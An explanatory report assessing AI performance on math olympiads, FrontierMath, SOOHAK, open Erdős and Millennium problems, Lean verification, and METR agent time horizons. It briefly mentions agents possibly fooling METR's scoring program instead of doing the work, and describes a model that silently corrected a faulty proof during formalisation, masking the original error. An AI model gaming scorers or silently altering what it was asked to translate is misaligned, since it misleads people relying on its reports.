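The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, most of them for the proof. This makes the IMO harder to do and to mark than a contest like the AIME, as the last problem of 2025 shows.

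A square grid has 2,025 rows and 2,025 columns. Matilda lays rectangular tiles of any size on it, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs?

Five tiles are enough on a 4-by-4 grid. The uncovered squares are the second in the first row, the fourth in the second row, the first in the third row and the third in the last row. One 2-by-2 tile fills the middle, and four 1-by-2 tiles fit around it like the sails of a windmill. Since 2,025 is 45 × 45, a larger version of the windmill works on the full grid with only 2,112 tiles. The more natural method, which leaves a diagonal uncovered and fills each side of it with strips, takes six tiles on the 4-by-4 grid and 2 × 2,024 = 4,048 on the full one.

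That is the right answer, but a contestant must also prove that no other placement of the uncovered squares would allow fewer tiles. Checking examples can't prove this, because there are far too many placements. A model that takes a vote among its attempts can also go wrong, because many of them may arrive at the tempting but incorrect answer of 4,048.

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind failed on this problem in 2025 and got full marks on the other five. Each scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold, while five students had perfect scores. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limits. The olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. In 2024, Google solved four problems but needed two to three days.

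An open model reached the same score within a year, by which time the 2025 problems had been public for months. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a score of 35 out of 42, marked by human experts. The system began with 128 attempted proofs of each problem, then checked and refined them.

#### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42 on the problems of a mathematics olympiad. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and they had to return their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade any human help and that the olympiad's organisers arranged the marking. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي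 صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that the ban covered hints, edits and having a person choose among several solutions. The companies did not publish how many attempts or how much computation their systems used.

The companies say the marking was official, but The Straits Times quotes no confirmation from the organisers. Their claim is still better supported than four other perfect scores from the same month. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 out of 42 for each. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the marking. Sun and colleagues found that models often overlook flaws in solutions, so a perfect mark from one is weak evidence that a proof is complete.

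At least six perfect scores, some of them doubtful, suggest that the IMO is no longer a hard test for leading systems. But a perfect score on the IMO, as on the AIME, can't show that AI is better than the best people.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to get past this ceiling with problems that a program can still mark easily. Mathematicians wrote original problems whose answers are hard to guess, often large numbers or other exact objects. Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate level to the early stages of research, and Tier 4 is research-level.

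When Epoch AI released the 50 problems of Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems could no longer distinguish between the best models.

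These scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. A wrong answer key rejects right answers, so the early scores were probably too low, but these errors can explain only a small part of the rise. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems had keys that rejected every right answer, and the 2025 model was equally good at the sound and faulty problems, its 5% would have been about 8.6% on a correct test, far below 97.6%.

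OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's original problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, but Epoch AI kept some back for testing. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it does make results on the ones Epoch AI kept back better evidence of a model's ability.

FrontierMath also gives credit only for the final answer. A model that found the windmill pattern but could not prove it was the best would get full credit under that scoring and very little at the IMO.

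### Leaked problems

Contest problems and their solutions soon spread across the web, and the next generation of models may train on them. A model that recalls a published solution can look as if it is reasoning. Developers try to prevent this by removing test problems from the training data, but they can do so only in data they control. Ficek and colleagues excluded the 2025 IOI and ICPC problems from the 22,000 they collected for training, but they started from a pre-trained model and used worked solutions from other companies' models. Any of these models could already have been trained on the 2025 problems.

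No model could have seen the 2026 contest's problems beforehand, so Nvidia's score should have dropped if its 2025 result had depended heavily on memorized solutions. The score rose from 502 on the 2025 problems to 535 in the live 2026 contest, even though the gold threshold fell by 77 points, which suggests that people found the new problems harder. The comparison isn't exact, because Nvidia had improved the system in between and had used the 2025 problems to choose its settings. But leaked solutions can't explain the 2026 result or the AtCoder one.

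### Problems with no answer

Contestants know that every contest problem has a solution, but questions people ask outside contests can rest on a mistake. SOOHAK, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, Seoul National University, EleutherAI and others, includes 99 problems that lack a necessary assumption or contradict themselves. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw.

The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports that no model reached 50% on the benchmark's flawed problems. GLM-5, an open model, came closest at just under 50%, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3 models stayed below 3%. Larger models and longer reasoning improved scores on ordinary problems but brought no comparable improvement on the flawed ones.

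Models probably guess at flawed problems instead of objecting to them because the usual training method rewards answers that match a key. An objection gets no reward, just like a wrong answer, while a guess is occasionally right, so training favours guessing. If this is the cause, developers could probably fix much of it by including flawed problems in training and rewarding models for noticing them. SOOHAK describes this skill as a target that current models do not directly address.

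The rest of the benchmark consists of 340 new problems at graduate and research level, which the contributors had to write without AI help. *Soohak* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 30.39% averaged over three attempts, and that 124 of the problems were not solved by any model.

These scores are out of date. The models tested were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and others of their generation, and FrontierMath scores show how much can change in a year. The plan was to keep SOOHAK's problems private until late 2026 and to test newer models on request. Until newer models are tested, the 30% shouldn't count as evidence of what AI can't do now. The result on flawed problems may still hold, since more computation didn't help, but that is a guess.

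SOOHAK also compared the models with people. Twenty-five participants, in five groups that ranged from IMO medallists to mathematicians with doctorates, had four and a half hours for a selection of 79 problems. Together they solved 51%, counting a problem if any group solved it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 61%. The selection was evidently easier than the 340 problems, on which the same model scored half as much. The participants with doctorates did worse than the students with olympiad experience. SOOHAK attributes this to the short time limit and the wide range of topics, which gave specialists little chance to use their expertise.

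### Which humans have the models beaten?

Reasoning models now perform well above the average expert in all of these contests. The contests differ in whether the models also beat the best human, and in whether they would still do so if the human had the same time and tools.

| Test | AI | Best human result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder exact division, 2026 | 8,300 points | 4,300 points | Better than the best humans in the same time |
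| IOI 2026 | 535.4 of 600 | 498.27 | Better than the best school student in the same time |
| ICPC finals, 2025 | 12 problems | 11 problems | Better than the best university team, by one problem |
| IMO 2026 | 42 of 42 | 42 (seven students) | Level with the best school students |
| SOOHAK, 79 problems | 61% | 51% (25 people combined) | Better than a small sample with little time |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 2026 | 97.6% | No direct comparison | Probably broader than any one mathematician |

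The AtCoder result is the best evidence for superhuman ability because the finalists were among the strongest in the world and the margin was large. The IOI and ICPC also have strong entrants (ICPC counts 60,948 students in its 2026 season), but both are limited to students, and the best programmer may not be a student.

Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not an equal-resource comparison, since no student had 760 advanced chips. The difference in equipment matters a great deal when comparing cost but less when comparing ability, because a student with those chips and no AI model to run on them could hardly have used them in five hours. Giving the human finalists an AI assistant would make the tools more equal, but the contest would then measure how much a person adds to the machine.

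Each of these contests also has only a handful of problems, and a model can do exceptionally well on five problems and still have surprising weaknesses elsewhere. The win at AtCoder is so clear that this is a small worry for contest programming. It would be a larger worry for a claim about programming in general, where specifications are vague and other people have to maintain the code.

Mathematics has no equivalent of AtCoder. Its main contest is for people under 20, and professional mathematicians don't normally compete on problems that someone has already solved. They choose their own questions and may spend years on one. A fair comparison with the best mathematicians has to use unsolved problems.

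## Do AI systems now surpass mathematicians on unsolved problems?

An unsolved problem has no answer key, so someone has to check the whole argument, either by reading it or by writing it in a language that a computer can check. It can also be hard to tell whether a problem is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions in published papers. The problems came from the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, where "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

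The claims have become much more impressive since then, but they are still hard to judge without knowing how many problems the system tried and who checked the answers.

### Trials that counted the failures

Google DeepMind reported unusually full results for Aletheia, a mathematics system that proposes, criticises and revises proofs. For a week in December 2025, DeepMind ran it on all 700 Erdős problems that an online database then marked as unsolved. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that 200 of the answers were clear enough to evaluate. Of these, 137 were fundamentally wrong, and another 50 were correct only under an interpretation that made the question trivial. Only 13 answered the question Erdős meant, which is 6.5% of the 200 and less than 2% of the 700.

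Aletheia scored 95.1% on a set of 30 olympiad-level problems. Difficulty explains part of the gap between this score and its results on unsolved problems, but the 50 empty answers suggest that wording also matters. Contest organisers word their problems to allow only one reading, while a research question often relies on the reader to know what would count as an interesting answer. DeepMind's researchers described the 13 problems it did solve as fairly elementary.

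First Proof, a project by a group of leading mathematicians, tests AI on questions from current research. The mathematicians who posed the problems in its February 2026 round had already solved them, though at least two had been open for years before that (OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026)). OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. It judged at least five of the proofs likely to be correct, but had to withdraw its confidence in another, and its staff sometimes prompted the model to refine an argument (Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*).

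*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes the June round, which had stricter rules. Only publicly available models could enter. Paid experts spent two days at Harvard grading the answers, and passed a proof if a journal would have accepted it with minor revisions. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of the ten problems right, depending on how one counts borderline cases. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model but could consult a "council" that included Claude and Gemini when it was stuck. On one problem, an AI completed an approach that the authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

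Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the best system got seven right, its true success rate on similar questions could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

In September 2026 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August. Bloom chose the problems, and each is stated in a formal language so that a system can't earn credit by answering an easier version of the question. The system must prove or disprove the formal statement within a fixed budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two within the budget, or five counting all its attempts.

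That is far below the 97.6% the same model scored on FrontierMath Tier 4, where the problems have known answers. But no mathematician had solved any of the 68 problems, so the result doesn't show that Astra is worse than a mathematician. It also doesn't rule out that Astra is better than Aletheia, because by August many of the easier Erdős problems had presumably been solved, some by AI, and Bloom was choosing problems for their significance.

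### The Navier–Stokes claim

On September 8, OpenAI claimed a far more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In the main equation,

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,

u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (resistance to flow) and f any outside force. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

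OpenAI's answer is that a flow can blow up. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the solution as a vortex that spirals towards a point while stretching along its axis. The terms for acceleration, momentum transfer, pressure and viscosity become enormous, but they cancel so exactly that the force f stays smooth, and the total energy stays finite. Clay's rules allow such a force, but the result leaves open whether a flow with no force acting on it can blow up.

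About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together on the Navier-Stokes problem and found the proof in 88 hours. A formal version that a computer could check took another 17 hours. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judges that if the result holds up, it is by far the most important proof an AI has found.

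How much of the idea came from the model is disputed. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved a related problem. Their work concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that problem first. The two allege that the company had access to their data and used their ideas, which it denies. The allegation does not affect whether the theorem is true, but it does affect how strongly the proof counts as evidence of the model's ability. Even a rumour of a breakthrough gives a solver reason to think that an attempt is likely to work.

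### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

OpenAI's formal proof is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. A file can contain extra axioms or deliberate gaps, marked with the word "sorry", so a reader has to check for both. If the file has neither and Lean accepts it, the formal theorem is almost certainly true.

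Lean can't check whether a formal theorem means what its author intended. For example, it would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and so no exceptions. A mistake in a long definition can make an impressive theorem trivially true in the same way. On a forum for Lean users, Rute (2025) recommends agreeing on the formal statement of an open problem before anyone tries to prove it, a practice that FrontierMath Erdős follows. Rute also warns that even an agreed statement could be wrong.

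A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying proof in ordinary language is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x = 0, instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model quietly corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

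Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in the Navier–Stokes proof. The written version of one lemma needs four extra derivatives of a function to control a certain quantity, while the closest Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore appears to be proven, but mathematicians who study the written proof to learn why it is true may be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

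A later claim depended on what the formal statement meant. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. This is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page written proof private and asked five outside physicists to assess the work. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists declared themselves satisfied on November 10, after checking that the formal statement matched the problem. They did not claim to understand the written proof fully.

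Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's proof establishes the wrong kind of existence. The official problem description rules out "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap, and Woit says that OpenAI has established none of them. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, calls the proof a "very important milestone". The two views are compatible, because a partial result can be a milestone without solving half of the prize problem. Verification in Lean doesn't establish which result the prize was meant for.

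### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every one came from a single agent answering a single prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes effort had needed a huge team of agents and millions of dollars. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000.

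The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, a formula whose zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from its predicted value. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have a real part (the first of the two numbers in a complex number) of exactly 1/2. The manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8. The predicted count of primes below x is therefore never off by much more than x^(7/8), whereas the hypothesis would reduce the error to about x^(1/2). Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a region that narrows as the second number grows. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

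OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 groups, or about 234, are claimed as full solutions. That is roughly 6% of the problems tried. The true figure could be lower if some proofs fail, or higher because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying enough cases. Most of the rest are general proofs.

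About 42% of the main results (some 156 groups) came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The share with a Lean proof was still about 42% in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). This is a little surprising, because formal proofs can now be written much faster. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports that 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

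Human readers have to check the other results, and the early signs were mixed. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. One of the three had a sign error, which OpenAI says its own audit found, and the other two relied on that paper. Other results also rely on new manuscripts that could be wrong. The manuscript that extends Hilbert's tenth problem (whether any procedure can decide if an equation has a solution) from whole numbers to fractions relies on two that nobody had confirmed by October 10.

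Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable and some to contain serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Bad writing slows checking, because an expert may give up on a correct proof. Models aren't yet a good substitute for expert readers. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that when she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, its answer was that the paper was "a serious hallucination".

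By early December, outside confirmation of the best-known claims stood as follows.

| Claim | Lean proof | What people outside OpenAI had confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes flows can blow up | Yes | The Lean code appears to prove the theorem, by a different route from the paper |
| No zeta zeros with real part above 7/8 | Yes | Another group repeated the check, and the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition |
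| Yang–Mills theory exists | Yes | Five physicists accept the formal statement, but critics say it is weaker than what the prize requires |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Specialists in formal proof have certified it |

The last claim came on November 20, when researchers said that AI had helped them prove the hypothesis itself. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports the certification and says mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that a computer has checked but no person has read in full. Because people took part, the proof is weaker evidence of what an AI can do alone. The researchers also made a new claim about the Navier–Stokes equations that day, but nobody outside their team had checked it.

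### The problems nobody hears about

OpenAI had released a smaller batch of results in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the mathematical arguments to an early version of Astra, although people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. None of the problems had seen progress on the main result for at least ten years, and each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten solutions in 20 attempts would suggest a much more capable model than ten in 2,000.

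The October release is better in this respect because it gives a total, but it doesn't identify the thousands of failures. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish them. Unlike the overall success rate, a list would show whether the model fails more or less at random or whether whole areas of mathematics are beyond it.

Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself. These questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when asked. If the model did pick some of its own problems, it may have picked ones it had a good chance of solving, in which case the 6% would overstate its success on questions that other people care about.

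Mathematicians also publish selectively. They rarely write up the problems they fail to solve, so nobody knows what share of open problems a leading specialist solves after a month of trying.

### Proving a statement and choosing one

Mathematicians also decide which statements are worth proving, invent concepts and notice when a result matters for something else. If OpenAI's model posed some of the October questions itself, it may have some of this ability, but nobody outside the company can tell.

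One case is evidence to the contrary. In December, outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that a proof by an OpenAI model also settled a harder question in theoretical computer science, about the minimum size of the circuits needed for certain computations. According to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which summarises a *New Scientist* report, the model had been working on a different task, and people recognised the wider significance. A mathematician who had proved the harder result would very probably have mentioned it.

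Much of the success so far comes from pushing existing methods further than people had the patience to. The zeta manuscript's stated contribution is to make two known methods compatible. The Yang–Mills proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban, of Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no such starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

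Guesses of this sort have a poor recent record. In August 2026 the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz suggested to a colleague that AI might one day prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. He thought she was joking. Two months later, according to Mint, OpenAI's manuscripts included a claimed proof. People also prove most theorems by combining known methods, so the lack of a new theory doesn't make these results less impressive as proofs.

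In everyday research, mathematicians still use AI mostly as an assistant. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### The 30-day standard

Barnett's forecast concerns only proving. It requires a 30-day comparison with individual mathematicians, which nobody has run yet. Time is clearly not the obstacle, since even Navier–Stokes took less than four days.

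The result would depend heavily on where the statements came from. OpenAI's 4,000 problems covered most areas of mathematics. If only half of the 234 claimed solutions are correct, the success rate is about 3%. A mathematician who tried the same list would know a few of the areas well but would need months of reading to understand many of the other questions. Probably no one could solve 3% of them at 30 days each. But people had already failed to solve these problems, so the list favours the machine. First Proof favoured people, at least in February, because its contributors had already solved the problems they submitted.

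If most of OpenAI's results hold up, its unreleased model probably already meets Barnett's standard, more than a year before his date of the end of 2027. But the standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because it compares the system with one person across all of mathematics. Most people would take "surpassing mathematicians" to mean beating a leading number theorist at number theory and a leading geometer at geometry, and there is much less evidence that the model can do that.

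A fair comparison would avoid both biases by using questions that mathematicians need answered for their current work. An independent group could collect the questions on a fixed date, before anyone had solved them, and draw a random sample. Specialists would write each question in Lean and agree that the formal version meant the same thing as the original. Lean lacks the necessary definitions for some fields, so proofs in those fields would need referees who didn't know whether a person or a machine had written them.

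The sample would have to be large. With 200 statements, a difference between solving 30% and solving 20% would be just enough to rule out luck. One person would need more than 16 years to spend 30 days on each statement, but 100 specialists could take two each, in their own fields, and finish in two months. A system that beat them would almost certainly beat any individual. Both sides would have the same access to published work and ordinary software, and the organisers would cap the machine's computing costs and publish every attempt.

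First Proof already has outside problem-setters and paid graders, so it could become such a test. It would need many more problems, a human team, and supervised runs of the companies' best unreleased models. In June, OpenAI was the only AI company that agreed to its rules.

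## How long a task can an agent finish, and how reliably?

Epoch AI's standard for superhuman mathematics counts the statements a system can settle in a fixed time. The best-known measure of agents is instead how long a task can get before their success rate falls below a set level. It comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. For the best models, this length has grown from half a minute to at least 16 hours in about four years. But those figures are for a success rate of 50%, which few employers would accept from an employee.

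### How METR measures a time horizon

METR defines the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures this. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR hires professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so successes in one hour and in four hours would make a two-hour task. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.

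Each agent makes six separate attempts at every task. Reviewers look at suspicious attempts, in case the agent fooled the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. For a task of length t, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, known as its 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, for example, the agent has an 80% chance on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour ones.

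An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do an employee's daily work, because the people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the next step depends on what the agent has already tried. The time horizon is therefore a better measure of sustained action than any contest score.

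### From 30 seconds to 16 hours

Most of the series below comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
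| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. Growth has sped up: the horizon increased 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

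The horizon at 80% is much shorter, at 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph with a 50% bar doesn't address reliability at all, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could badly distort the result.

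The highest measurements in the series are also very uncertain. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The confidence interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours. According to METR (2026), the current suite has 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the figure for Mythos is best treated as a lower bound.

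The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by the typical difference between one person and another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time too.

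The same proportional increase in time horizon may also take more progress at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond that range difficulty rises much as METR assumed. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the easier range, so the later gains represent more progress than a straight line on METR's chart suggests.

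#### Tasks that need judgement

METR published a new task suite on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says the suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

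In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The philosophy result doesn't fit neatly into a simple contrast between reasoning and acting. Judging an argument requires no tools or long chain of actions, and Barnett thought even analytic philosophy might count as pure reasoning. The models' weakness here fits the distinction between work that a program can check and work that it can't.

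### How small errors compound

An agent can fail at a long task even when every step is easy. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for single steps.

In the simplest model, a long task is like a long proof, where one failed step ruins the whole. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time.

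METR's tasks don't come divided into steps, but the philosopher Toby Ord noticed that the results looked much as if agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human working time. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, describe his model and test it on newer systems. Under a constant failure rate, success decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

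P(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32h. The same calculation gives a 90% horizon of about 0.15h and a 99% horizon of about 0.014h, so the horizon gets much shorter as the required reliability rises.

If Mythos failed at a constant rate, as Ord's model assumes, its 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours. The measured 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, so its success curve is flatter than the model's. Mythos does worse than the model predicts on tasks shorter than 16 hours and should do better on longer ones.

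#### Why the curve is flatter

Mineault and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier models. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the 80% horizon was about 0.3 times the 50% horizon, as Ord's model predicts. From GPT-4 to Mythos, it was about 0.2 times. They conclude that the failure rate of newer models declines as a task goes on, and suggest that current post-training taught these models some of the skills people use to get through long tasks. For people the ratio is only 0.04, so a 50% horizon of 100 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

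A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve without any such skill. Suppose an agent has a low failure rate on familiar tasks and a high one on unfamiliar tasks. It will fail at many unfamiliar tasks even when they are short, and most of the long tasks it completes will be familiar. Average success will then decline more gently with task length than it would under a constant failure rate, even though the agent never improves during a task. Errors in the recorded human times would also flatten the curve, because some tasks would be harder or easier than those times imply.

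METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the mixture of tasks is a large part of the explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of that length had the same failure rate, so many uniform successes and failures would be very unlikely.

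The Mythos figures alone can't settle the matter. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the shortfall is larger than it looks. At 24 hours, for example, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 7.7 hours. But at 9.6 hours, it would predict exactly the measured 3.1 hours, and 9.6 would be well inside a confidence interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. The 80% figure is uncertain too. Naam puts it at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which would halve the shortfall. The consistent ratio across several years of models, most of which had horizons comfortably within the range of METR's suite, is better evidence than the Mythos ratio.

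Whatever its cause, the flatter curve implies a shorter horizon at very high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. METR's logistic curve, fitted to 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, gives about 4 minutes. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the points used to draw the curves, but they show how much a claim about "16-hour tasks" depends on the success rate used.

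### When trying again helps

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), but its chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or 43%.

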